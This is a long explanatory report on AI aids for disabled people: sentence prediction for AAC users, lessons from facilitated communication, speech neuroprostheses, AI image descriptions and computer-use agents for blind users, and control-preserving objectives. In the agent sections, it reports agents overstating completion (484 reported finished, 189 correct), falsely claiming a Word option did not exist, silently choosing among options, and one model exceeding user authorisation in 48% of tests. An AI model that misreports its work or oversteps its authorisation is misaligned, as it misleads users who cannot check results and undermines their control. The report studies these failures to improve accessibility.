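Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods and devices people use when they can't rely on speech. They include gestures, picture cards, boards printed with letters, and apps that read aloud what the user types. Someone who can move only their eyes can type by resting their gaze on the letters of an on-screen keyboard. Others press a switch, blink, or puff air into a tube, and may have to do so several times for each letter.

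All of this is slow. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, put speech at over 150 words per minute and give 2 words per minute as an example of a slow text interface. People who type with their eyes usually manage fewer than 10, according to Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*. At these speeds, a sentence of ten words takes very different amounts of time:

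| | Words per minute | Time for ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 150 | 4 seconds |
| One AAC user typing on a phone with his fingers | 31 | 19 seconds |
| One AAC user typing with his eyes | 8 | 75 seconds |
| A very slow text interface | 2 | 5 minutes |

After 75 seconds, the other people at a dinner table have usually changed the subject. Some listeners also think less of a person who replies slowly. AAC users can prepare sentences in advance, but then they can't respond to what somebody has just said. Having a helper supply some of the words can save a lot of time, but it may also change what the person says. In the best-known case, human helpers changed what people said without knowing it.

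### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters. The method became popular in the 1990s, especially for autistic people who spoke little or not at all. Some people appeared to type whole sentences, though professionals had believed they could not read.

Observers couldn't tell who was choosing the letters by watching the typing, so researchers varied what the person typing and the facilitator each saw. In *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 people from an autism programme in New York State, with nine facilitators. They picked the programme's most competent typists, showed them pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type the names. In some trials, the facilitator saw no picture.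 In others, the facilitator and the person typing each saw a picture, which might be the same or different. In a third set, the person typed without physical support.

Suppose a man sees a key and his facilitator sees a cup. If he is choosing the letters, they should spell "key". In the experiment, when the two pictures differed, the only ones named correctly were the facilitators'. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website run by critics of facilitated communication, reports that judges scored 180 trials and found no clearly correct response to the disabled person's picture. The facilitators had firmly believed in the method, and before the test they had told the participants that it was meant to show others that facilitated communication was real.

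Later experiments suggest how an honest helper can take over without noticing. The same website's *Controlled Studies* describes 2003 work by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which students acted as facilitators and tried to sense another person's answers from tiny muscle movements. The other person worked for the researchers and could not hear the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly more often than they would have by chance, and they believed the other person had considerably influenced the answers.

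The mistake has harmed people. In a case published in 1995, a father was accused of sexual abuse in facilitated messages. He had to leave home and had no contact with his son for six months. In tests, the son's answers were correct only when the facilitator knew the answer. In another case, a person conveyed no messages through facilitated typing but was completely accurate when exchanging pictures, and preferred to communicate that way.

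Systematic reviews have reached the same conclusion as Wheeler and colleagues. The 2014 review *Facilitated communication and authorship* found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, examined 18 newer papers, none of which tested authorship. It also noted that at least 19 professional and advocacy organisations warn against the method.

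The method still has defenders. Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Perspective*, argue that tests in unfamiliar settings make autistic people anxious and that researchers who presume incompetence design tests accordingly. They count over 100 papers that support the method and about 40 that don't. They also point to people who began with a facilitator and now type independently.

Anxiety could explain why someone types nothing or makes mistakes, but it doesn't easily explain why the typed answer matches a picture that only the facilitator has seen. Some researchers also tried to keep participants comfortable. In a Finnish study of 11 pairs, published in 2014, familiar staff ran sessions much like ordinary ones, but the pairs gave only three correct or partly correct answers when the facilitator didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard. Most of the supportive papers analyse the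 messages or the movements without controlling what the facilitator knows, so the number of such papers doesn't settle who the author is. Someone who now types alone is clearly the author of what they type now, but that doesn't show who wrote their earlier facilitated messages, or anyone else's.

The argument has since moved to newer methods, such as the "rapid prompting method" and "spelling to communicate", in which the facilitator usually holds up a letterboard and prompts the person without guiding their hand. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for controlled tests of authorship and found none that met their criteria. Their search turned up 5,856 studies, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. The reviewers want people to stop using these methods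 until independent tests show that they work.

An empty review shows that nobody has adequately tested the letterboards, not that they fail. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) argues that the reviewers chose criteria they knew no study would meet and excluded research on eye movements. In the best-known eye-movement study, the psychologist Vikram Jaswal found that letterboard users looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them, according to The Transmitter. This is evidence that the users are not passive. But a person can also look at a letter because somebody has cued them to, and Jaswal chose not to include a test in which the facilitator didn't know the answer.

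David Amaral, a journal editor, thinks these methods may help some autistic people and wants such tests run with enough people to find out which ones. That seems the right approach. If a person and their facilitator fail a test, the typed words probably weren't the person's own, but the person may still have plenty to say and needs another way to say it. Until a pair has passed a test, it would be unwise to use a facilitated message to decide where someone lives or what medicine they take.

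### From word prediction to whole sentences

Prediction software has helped AAC users for decades. Early systems suggested the rest of a word, or the next word, based on the few words before it. Users could save some typing by selecting a correct suggestion, but the savings were limited because the software could predict only a short way ahead and reading the suggestions took time.

Large language models can use much more of the conversation, so they can predict whole sentences. *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies of what this would mean for AAC users, who would prompt an AI and choose from its phrases instead of typing their own. Participants thought this could save them time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to match their own style.

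Cai and colleagues, mostly at Google, built SpeakFaster, a system in which the user types the first letter of each word and a model offers up to five sentences that fit both the letters and the conversation so far. In the researchers' example, a man who wants to say "I saw him play in the bedroom" types "ishpitb". If the right sentence appears, he selects it and the device speaks it.

Typing the full sentence would take 29 keystrokes, including spaces, and speaking it would take one more action. With SpeakFaster, he needs only seven letters and one selection, and the model supplies the remaining 16 of the sentence's 23 letters.

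Suppose the nearest sentence on the list is "I saw him play in the backyard", which fits the same seven letters. He can select that sentence, select "backyard", choose "bedroom" from a list of alternatives and have the device speak. This takes 11 actions, still far fewer than 30. If the model fails completely, he can spell out every word. But if he is tired and doesn't correct "backyard", his listener will look for the child in the wrong place.

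Other designs leave the model to decide more:

| | What the user enters | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Word completion | I saw him play in the bedr | The last three letters |
| First letters | ishpitb | The other 16 letters |
| Keywords | him, bedroom | The other words, and whether it is a statement, a question or an order |
| Suggested reply | Nothing | The whole sentence |

From the keywords alone, the model could equally well produce "Is he in the bedroom?" or "Keep him out of the bedroom". The user can still reject these sentences, but the model is now suggesting what to say as well as how to say it.

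The share of letters a person types is therefore a poor measure of authorship. The man who types "ishpitb" has already composed his sentence, so he can tell when the model gets it wrong. He is like the woman who tells her personal assistant which clothes to fetch. Someone who picks a suggested reply may not have had any sentence in mind, which makes it easier to accept one that is only roughly right.

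Cai and colleagues tested SpeakFaster with two men who had the nerve disease ALS and typed with their eyes. When the first man copied set dialogues, his speed rose from 4.1 to 6.5 words per minute. When he composed his own replies, it rose from 4.4 to 6.4, but he wrote so few that the increase could have been chance. The second man averaged 10.4 words per minute with SpeakFaster, compared with 8.1 in his everyday typing. These are useful gains, though both men still typed far more slowly than people speak.

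The system predicted the first man's own words less well than those in the set dialogues. When he asked it to replace a wrong word, the replacement he chose was among its suggestions 58% of the time in the set dialogues but only 21% of the time in his own. A system can therefore look better in a test than it will be when people have their own things to say. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities*, a 2025 paper on typing by blinking, compares typing speeds on just four messages, including "Hot" and "Curtain". Frisch and colleagues suggest also asking people to write things they expect to be difficult for the system. This would show whether users can say something the model would never have predicted.

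### A model trained on one man's messages

One way to make a model sound more like the user is to train it on the user's own words. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used AAC full time for over a decade, tried this on himself. He types on his phone and usually shows people the screen, because his face conveys his tone better than a synthetic voice does. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2025) describes how he saved 19,764 messages from seven months of face-to-face conversation, trained a language model on most of them, and then used its suggestions for three months.

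He accepted suggestions in only 153 of the 6,564 messages he wrote in that time, or about 2%. Most often he accepted a single word, though he once accepted 55. He generally felt in control of how the app represented him, giving an average rating of 3.9 out of 5.

The model was most useful to Weinberg when he explained his research. In one conversation that mixed Spanish and English, he typed 8 words of a 25-word message and the model supplied the rest, in the same mix. In another, it ended his sentence with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." He hadn't intended to say this, but it was true, so he accepted it. A person can take responsibility for a sentence they didn't think of, much as people sign letters that someone else has drafted. But Weinberg also noticed that the model pulled conversations towards familiar patterns and narrowed what he said.

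At other times it got in his way. While he was rushing through an airport, it made 130 suggestions and he rejected them all. It brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work. Because people read his screen as he typed, some mistook the suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

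Even before the model existed, he swore less and made fewer dark jokes because he knew the app was saving his words. He went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He and his colleagues then removed offensive messages from the training data, partly because he didn't trust a model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment and wanted to do that himself.

This is a detailed account of one person, who types quickly and helped to design the system. Someone who types 8 words per minute has much more reason to accept a suggestion that is nearly right, so the 2% figure may not apply to them. The model was also small and had access only to the message he was writing, not the conversation. A better model would produce more suggestions worth accepting, and the user might then check less carefully that each one was what they meant.

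### Speech from brain signals

Some people with paralysis can now speak using electrodes implanted in the brain. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with ALS who tries to speak while electrodes record activity in the brain area that controls the muscles of speech. A computer estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into the most likely words. The system got 97.5% of his words right at about 32 words per minute. If errors were spread evenly, more than a fifth of ten-word sentences would contain one.

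The computer needs the language model because the brain signals are ambiguous. Suppose a man is commenting on a meal and the signals favour "the dinner was mad" over "the dinner was bad" by 60% to 40%. The language model estimates that "bad" is 20 times as likely as "mad" after "the dinner was". Multiplying 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 20 gives scores of 0.6 for "mad" and 8 for "bad", so the computer chooses "bad" with 93% confidence. This corrects an error if he meant "bad", but if he was joking about a chaotic evening, it replaces his words with something more ordinary. The numbers are invented, but any system that favours likely words will sometimes replace an unusual word that the speaker intended.

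The alternative is to leave out the language model. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues turned the same man's brain signals directly into sound. He could stress a word, make a sentence sound like a question and sing simple tunes, and he wasn't limited to words in a dictionary. But listeners understood only a little over half of his words, so for now he has to choose between being understood and controlling every sound.

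An implant might also speak words that the person meant to keep private. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues worked with four people and could decode some sentences that participants only imagined saying. When participants counted shapes on a screen, the researchers could detect traces of the numbers, though nobody had asked participants to say the numbers in their heads.

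The team tested two safeguards. For people who try to speak aloud, they trained the decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. For people who prefer to imagine the words, which is less tiring, they required an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", to switch the decoder on. The system recognised the phrase more than 98% of the time. A phrase like this keeps the device from speaking the user's thoughts before it is switched on, but it may still speak a stray thought afterwards. If the device showed the text before speaking it, the person would have another chance to stop it, but the conversation would be slower.

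### Voice, jokes and being rushed

Engineers tend to measure words per minute, but users also care about sounding like themselves. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (Hope, Francis and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys, a week apart, of the same three nonbinary people who use speech-generating devices. One had chosen a voice because people could understand it, although it didn't suit their identity. Another had used a voice that fitted worse because the app didn't then let them change its pitch. "Its my voice and i want the power", one participant wrote. Participants asked for regional accents, more voices that are neither male nor female, and several voices to switch between. One wanted a deliberately uncanny voice, which a company trying to make voices more natural would be unlikely to offer.

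They also disliked being hurried. "People try to rush me, that makes me struggle", one said. Others mentioned people who don't wait. Three people can't show how common this is, but their comments suggest that listeners could help by waiting, which leaves every word to the user. Hope and colleagues propose training people to wait and having devices show when someone is composing a message. This would help more in a conversation between friends than at a counter with a queue.

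Speed matters especially for humour, because a joke may stop being funny once the conversation has moved on. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), Weinberg and colleagues explored ways for AI to help AAC users make humorous comments in time. They report that some users were willing to give up a degree of authorship for speed, while others worried that the words would no longer feel like their own. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) argues that control over a conversation includes taking part on time, remaining the author and being recognisable as oneself. By that standard, people who always speak too late have lost some control even if they get every word exactly right.

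Beth Moulam, a British AAC user, worries about what companies will do with the technology. In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* (2026), she warns that if makers replace a model designed for AAC users with a mainstream one, the new model may fail to predict what disabled people want to say, so they would have to spell out more words. She also objects to AI voices that need a subscription or work only online. "What can be more harmful than being silenced?" she asks. Weinberg ran into a milder form of this problem on a camping trip, when he had no signal and had to turn the suggestions off. He could still type and show people his screen, but someone whose only voice works online would be unable to speak.

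### How well the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to offer several sentences and let the user choose. In SpeakFaster, the benefit of adding more options levelled off at about five. But choosing takes time. Cai and colleagues also tested the system on 19 people who could type with their hands. These people took three to six times as long to choose a sentence as to press the next key. When they composed their own replies with SpeakFaster, they pressed far fewer keys but were about 10% slower on average than when typing normally. Only people for whom each keystroke is slow or tiring are likely to benefit.

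When these 19 people copied set sentences, they made about as many mistakes with SpeakFaster as without it. But they had the correct sentence in front of them, so this doesn't show how often people accept a slightly wrong suggestion in a real conversation. Having five options to choose from also doesn't protect people if all five are wrong and starting again takes two minutes.

If editing takes little enough effort, users can fix a suggestion that is close to what they mean before speaking it. Weinberg could accept a suggestion up to any word he liked. In the 153 messages in which he accepted suggestions, he took every word the model had offered in 114 and only some of the words in 39. So he did use the feature, but he has good use of his hands. For people who type slowly, rejecting or editing a suggestion can take far more effort than accepting it. SpeakFaster's single-word replacement is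 a better design for them, though it needs to suggest the right word more than a fifth of the time. Frisch and colleagues propose recording when users correct a suggestion and when they let it pass, and later asking them to review their own logs and rate how well the words matched what they meant. This would provide evidence that is now missing.

Marking the machine's words can help the user recognize them without making their source clear to other readers. On Weinberg's screen, suggestions appeared as "ghost text" after the cursor until he accepted them, so he could tell them from his own words. His friends could also see the suggestions, and they attributed them to him despite the marking. A screen that only the user can see would prevent this, but Weinberg likes people to read along because it speeds up the conversation.

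Devices could also tell listeners which words came from AI. Moulam thinks the European Union's AI Act appears to require this. The Act does require some AI-generated text to carry a machine-readable mark, but it exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. It isn't obvious whether a device that turns seven letters into a sentence qualifies for this exemption.

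None of these studies tested how such labels affect listeners. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* notes that AAC users already face undue doubts about whether their words are their own. A label on every sentence could make this worse, and other people don't announce when their phone finishes a word for them. A private record that the user can show when authorship matters, for example in an exam or a court case, would cause less harm. It could prove which letters the person typed and which options they rejected, which was never possible with facilitated communication.

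Finally, users can switch prediction off, as Weinberg could with a button at the top of his screen. Moulam warns that an on-off button isn't enough, because some AAC users might press it by accident or misunderstand what it does. The button is also of little use to someone who would need five minutes to say ten words without prediction. Prediction could have settings between on and off, so that a user might get whole sentences at the pharmacy, single words with friends and no help with a joke. Whatever the setting, the device should let them spell out any word they like, including one that the model flags as a mistake.

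## Can blind users steer and check AI that sees or acts for them?

Someone who uses a speech device can usually read a suggested sentence before the device speaks it. Blind people often can't check an AI's work this way. Many use AI to describe photographs, objects and surroundings. Some also use computer-use agents, which operate websites and applications on a user's instructions, such as to buy a train ticket. In both cases, the user may have no way to tell what the system got wrong or which choices it made.

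Screen readers' mistakes are easier to deal with than those in AI image descriptions. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) explains that a screen reader converts text that already exists, so someone who hears a garbled word can go through it letter by letter. An AI model that describes a photograph writes new text, which is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

### What people use AI descriptions for

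The best figures come from a 2025 survey of 1,735 American adults by the American Foundation for the Blind. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse responses from the 622 people who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of the 290 who were blind or had low vision, 93% used AI to read text, and more than three-quarters used it for photos, scenes, or details such as what is in a can. Half of the 290 used it every day.

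In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 79% of blind and low-vision participants used such tools. The foundation surveyed disabled people who already used AI at least occasionally, so the share among all blind people is probably lower.

Most users called the descriptions "mostly accurate", and disabled users were more likely to do so than non-disabled users (59% compared with 52%). Disabled users were less likely to say this about AI captions, which turn speech into text (50% compared with 59%). According to SmarterArticles, *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) takes this pattern as a sign that disabled people can detect mistakes in captions more easily than in descriptions. A deaf person can compare a caption with the speaker's lips and expression, but a blind person may have nothing to compare a description with. If so, high ratings from blind users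 are weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

Sixty-one of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21%) said a mistake in a description had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. The blind and low-vision users also used descriptions far more often, so any single description may be no more likely to harm them. But people can report only the mistakes they discovered.

One participant asked an AI tool how to use a tube of ointment, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". This error was obvious, but the participant might have followed a more plausible one, such as an instruction to apply the ointment three times a day instead of once.

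An accurate description can also leave out what matters. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a case in which an AI system had the relevant visual information but never mentioned it. Checking every sentence of the description would not have revealed the omission.

### How users check an answer

Blind users often check AI's answers with another person. Another participant in the survey had used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read, and avoided serious errors only by going over the answers with someone else. The person who asked about the ointment now plans to do the same with medicine labels. Some services make this easier. Be My Eyes, an app that offers AI descriptions, still lets users reach a sighted volunteer by video. Aira, a company that connects blind people with trained assistants, has added AI but is keeping its staff, according to Semafor's *How AI is making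 assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026). Its assistants are still needed for tasks such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase.

Blind users give up some privacy when they ask a person for help. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of users would rather have AI than a person read them sensitive information, as long as the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would still prefer it. A blind man might use AI to read a letter from his bank so that his neighbour doesn't see it, but he loses that privacy if he has to ask the neighbour whether the AI was right.

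In *Position*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that the systems themselves should do more of the checking. For a medicine label, they would treat the dose and frequency as critical. If the photo is blurred or two readings conflict, the system should ask for another photo or send the user to a pharmacist. They also want developers to measure how often the system correctly declines to answer.

Their argument draws on 778 examples of tasks in which blind and low-vision people need help. The examples come from 417 research publications rather than records of what people asked for, so the numbers partly reflect what interests researchers. Reading and using text accounts for 293 of the examples, and getting around safely for 253. In both, a system can be wrong without the user noticing. If it describes a crossing as clear, a blind pedestrian can't quickly confirm this before stepping out.

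Hu and colleagues argue that more capable models won't solve the problem, because a model can be good at many tasks and still be unreliable for people who can't detect its errors. This is partly right. A model that misreads one label in a thousand is much safer than one that misreads one in twenty, though its users will have less reason to check. But the claim that larger models can't fix these failures goes too far, because Hu and colleagues classified published tasks and did not test whether newer models still fail at them.

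### Why agents are hard to follow

A computer-use agent repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action such as clicking a button, and carries it out. To read the screen, it may use a screenshot, the software's own list of buttons, fields and labels, or both. On a web page, this list is called the accessibility tree, and screen readers use it too.

Sighted people can watch an agent move through a website and stop it when it goes wrong. Blind people usually get little feedback they can use. They also operate computers differently, as Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, measured. They recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks, and then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic:

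| | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99.1% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 84.6% | 211 seconds |
| Claude, with mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Claude, with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |

The blind and low-vision participants never used a mouse, so an agent that works well only with a mouse can't easily show them how to do a task or hand it over halfway through in a way they can follow.

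The agent often did everything except the last step, such as pressing "Save". Blind participants tended to look for confirmation, such as the word "Saved", before they stopped, so an agent that doesn't do this skips a check its user would have made.

### Three weeks with an agent

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked eight blind people to use an agent on their own computers for three weeks. They built a program that let participants type commands and hear what the agent did after each action. Participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, mostly for work such as editing documents and spreadsheets. The agent used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

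It completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at the rest. When the researchers ran the same commands with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 48.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Commands that an agent only partly completes may cause blind users the most trouble. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. When asked for a footer with a centred page number, one put the number on the right. A sighted person would notice these mistakes at a glance, but a blind person has to look up the formatting to find them. Agents can also wrongly report that something is impossible. One reported that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins, and a user who believed this would have stopped looking.

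The 52.5% covers only the tasks participants chose to try. Some kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Some also stopped asking for certain kinds of task after repeated failures, which is a limited form of the abandonment seen with other devices. The researchers encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day, so the number of commands doesn't show how much they would have used the agent otherwise.

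In interviews, participants often wanted to know what was on the screen, what had changed and what they could do next, rather than have the agent finish the task for them. "I may not want it to do the whole task for me", one said. Participants also wanted the agent to check with them before important or irreversible actions. One hoped to learn the steps and do the task alone next time. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to guide screen reader users through a task and revises its instructions when a step doesn't work.

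### Are newer agents good enough?

GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones are much better at operating computers. On OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. On a later set, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

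The OSWorld 2.0 scores include credit for partly completed tasks. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when a task counts only if it is entirely right. (Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for this test, so the scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.) Partial credit would also raise GPT-5's score in the diary study from 52.5% to about 76%, without making its users any better off, because GPT-5 had done 68.3% of the necessary steps on average when it partly completed a command.

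These benchmarks also test agents working alone, so they don't show whether a blind person could follow or correct them. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes a test that tries to cover this. Agents must explain each step in words that suit someone who can't see the screen, and in 43 of the 225 tasks they must stop and ask before a final action. For example, an agent may fill in a payment form but must not submit it without permission. In a trial on 25 tasks, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded at 44%, though it received only text and might have done better with screenshots.

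Newer models may at least be better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed what the user had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But an agent can stay within its instructions and still make a choice that its user would have liked to make themselves.

### Choices that users never hear about

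In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such choices before designing an agent that pauses to let users make them. Four blind or low-vision people used an ordinary web agent for a week and made 576 requests that it could in principle carry out. The agent reported finishing 484 of them, but by the researchers' standard it had completed only 189 of those (39%) correctly.

In 113 of the other cases, it had simply failed. In the remaining 182, the user's request had left something open. Sometimes the request lacked a detail, such as a flight date, and sometimes several options fitted and the agent picked one. Counting all of these as errors is a little harsh, since the user may have been happy with the result. However, in interviews about some of their tasks, participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such situations. The figure comes from only four people, but it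 shows why telling users to give better instructions is not enough, since they can't state a preference between options they don't know exist.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Before each step, Morae gives a language model the user's request, a screenshot, a simplified version of the page's code and a record of the steps taken so far. The model first picks out the actions needed to reveal the user's options, such as searching for a product and sorting the results.

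It then generates questions for itself. Do several items fit the request? Did the user leave out something important? It can answer yes or no, or decide that a question is unanswerable or unimportant and move on. A single "yes" means that the user has a choice to make. The model also judges whether it has collected enough information for the user to choose sensibly. What happens next depends on these answers:

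| Situation | Morae's next step |
|---|---|
| It has not yet done what is needed to reveal the options | Do that first |
| There is a choice, but too little information about it | Collect more details from the page |
| There is a choice, and enough information | Pause and ask the user |
| There is no choice to make | Carry on |

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive sound and creates a small form with headings and buttons that a screen reader can navigate. It also makes different sounds for clicking and typing, so the user can follow what it is doing. Afterwards, the user can have a second AI model check the result.

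Suppose a blind woman asks an agent to "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart", an example from the study. The shop has three flavours at $1.29 (these details are invented): grape, rated 3.1 out of 5; lemon, rated 4.2; and peach, rated 4.7.

**Without the pause**, the agent searches for sparkling water, sorts the results by price, adds the first item, which is grape, and reports that it has finished. The woman has what she asked for, but she doesn't know that peach was also available. To find out, she would have to go through the results with her screen reader, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

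**With the pause**, Morae also searches and sorts, then detects that three products fit the request. It has only their names and prices, so it collects the ratings. It pauses and lists the three flavours with their ratings. The woman chooses peach, and Morae adds it to the cart.

The pause only wastes her time if she doesn't care about flavours. Even if she does, it gives her only part of a sighted shopper's control, because the model selects which differences to mention. For example, if the peach water contains a sweetener that gives her headaches, a form that lists only flavours and ratings would lead her to choose it more confidently than before.

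### Does pausing help?

Peng and colleagues first tested whether Morae paused at the right moments. They compared it with Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, on 128 tasks that needed a pause and 128 that didn't. For the tasks that needed a pause, success meant pausing at the correct step.

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Tasks that did not | 44.8% | 55.5% |
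| All tasks | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae did better when there was something to ask about and worse when there wasn't. About four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made.

Half of the test tasks needed a pause for the user to choose, which favours Morae if choices are rarer in everyday use. On these figures, Morae would succeed more often than Operator only if more than about 42% of tasks involved a choice. In the field study, at least 32% of tasks did (182 of 576). The share could be as high as 48%, because the researchers did not classify the 92 tasks that the agent never finished. Either agent could therefore succeed more often overall, and the case for Morae depends on how much users value being asked.

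Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks on shopping, calendar and document websites with Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the basic agent on which Morae was built:

| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |

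All ten participants preferred Morae, and they rated it 6.7 out of 7 for control over their choices. Morae took about 50% longer per task than Operator. But if the reported times are averages over all nine tasks, the time spent per successful task was about 212 seconds with Morae and 200 with Operator, because Operator completed fewer tasks.

The pauses probably don't explain all of Morae's advantage over Operator. Operator ran in a remote browser and showed its work as images, which screen readers can't read, so participants would probably have found it harder to use even if it had asked the same questions. The researchers also took the tasks from their own test set. They report that people's choices were more varied with Morae, but picking flavours at random would also produce variety, so the number of choices that matched people's preferences is better evidence.

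Participants differed in how often they wanted the agent to pause. One was happy to let it carry on but thought other blind people might want to be asked more often. Another wanted to know how confident the agent was in its suggestions. Peng and colleagues propose adapting the threshold for pausing to the person and the task, so that an agent would pause more readily at a payment than while scrolling.

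### Agents and badly built websites

Blind people have good reason to want even imperfect agents. *American Foundation for the Blind Releases Barriers to Digital Inclusion* (Council for Exceptional Children) describes the foundation's 2022 survey, in which people reported barriers to booking travel, ordering food and applying for jobs online. The four people in Peng and colleagues' field study completed 40% of tasks with the ordinary agent and 25% with only a screen reader, and the agent was about five times as fast. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which 30 blind and low-vision people had more success with tasks and a better experience when they used a system for browsing by conversation than when they used screen readers. The system was a research prototype, so commercial agents may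 not do as well.

Companies may treat agents as an excuse not to fix their websites. Some people hope for the opposite, because agents and screen readers can use the same labels, and shops that want agents to be able to buy things may label their buttons. Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined two collections of Android app screens that researchers use to train agents. Of the elements that needed a description, only 18% had one in the 2017 collection and 57% in the 2024 collection. An agent that relies on these labels has trouble in the same places as a blind person. AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services, tested agents on six websites. According to A11y explained, agents completed 31% of tasks on the worst site before AudioEye fixed its accessibility problems and 96% afterwards.

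But this incentive may not last. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified without using the accessibility tree. As agents get better at working from screenshots, a shop loses less by leaving its buttons unlabelled. In *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, Flanagan (2026) reports that people who set web standards are discussing how agents will affect accessibility, and thinks the effect could be good, bad or negligible.

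Companies might also use agents to support claims that their websites are accessible. Steenhout, an accessibility specialist, objects in *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?* (2026) that getting through a checkout with a screen reader shows only that one agent completed one route, not how much effort the same checkout would take a person.

A blind person needs an accessible website to check what an agent has done, so an agent can't replace one. If the shop's pages work with her screen reader, the woman buying sparkling water can open her cart, find the grape flavor and change it to peach. If they don't, she needs the agent more and has to trust its report of what is in the cart.

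## Can keeping people in control be made an AI system's objective?

Morae pauses to let its user choose because its designers added a step that looks for choices. Engineers often train AI systems to raise a numerical score, called an objective, and some researchers want that score to measure how much control a person has. If they could write such a score, the system might learn to protect that control in situations its designers never thought of.

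The two main designs are a system that infers what the person wants and helps bring it about, and one that increases what the person can bring about, whatever they want. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair is in a hallway with several closed doors. A robot that infers goals might predict that he is going to the kitchen and open that door. A robot that increases his options would open every door that leads somewhere different and let him choose.

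### Helping with a goal the robot has to guess

The standard model of goal inference is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these as it watches the person act. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so designers don't have to build in either behaviour separately.

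This seems to suit self-direction, since the robot's only aim is the person's own. But in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note that a robot generally can't compute the best strategy while it is working, because it would have to plan for everything it might come to believe. They show that a common shortcut, assuming that people act as if the robot weren't there, can leave a person unable to correct the robot.

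In their example, a man and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, each made of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and it is the man's turn. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The man wants A, but suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 30% to A and 70% to B.

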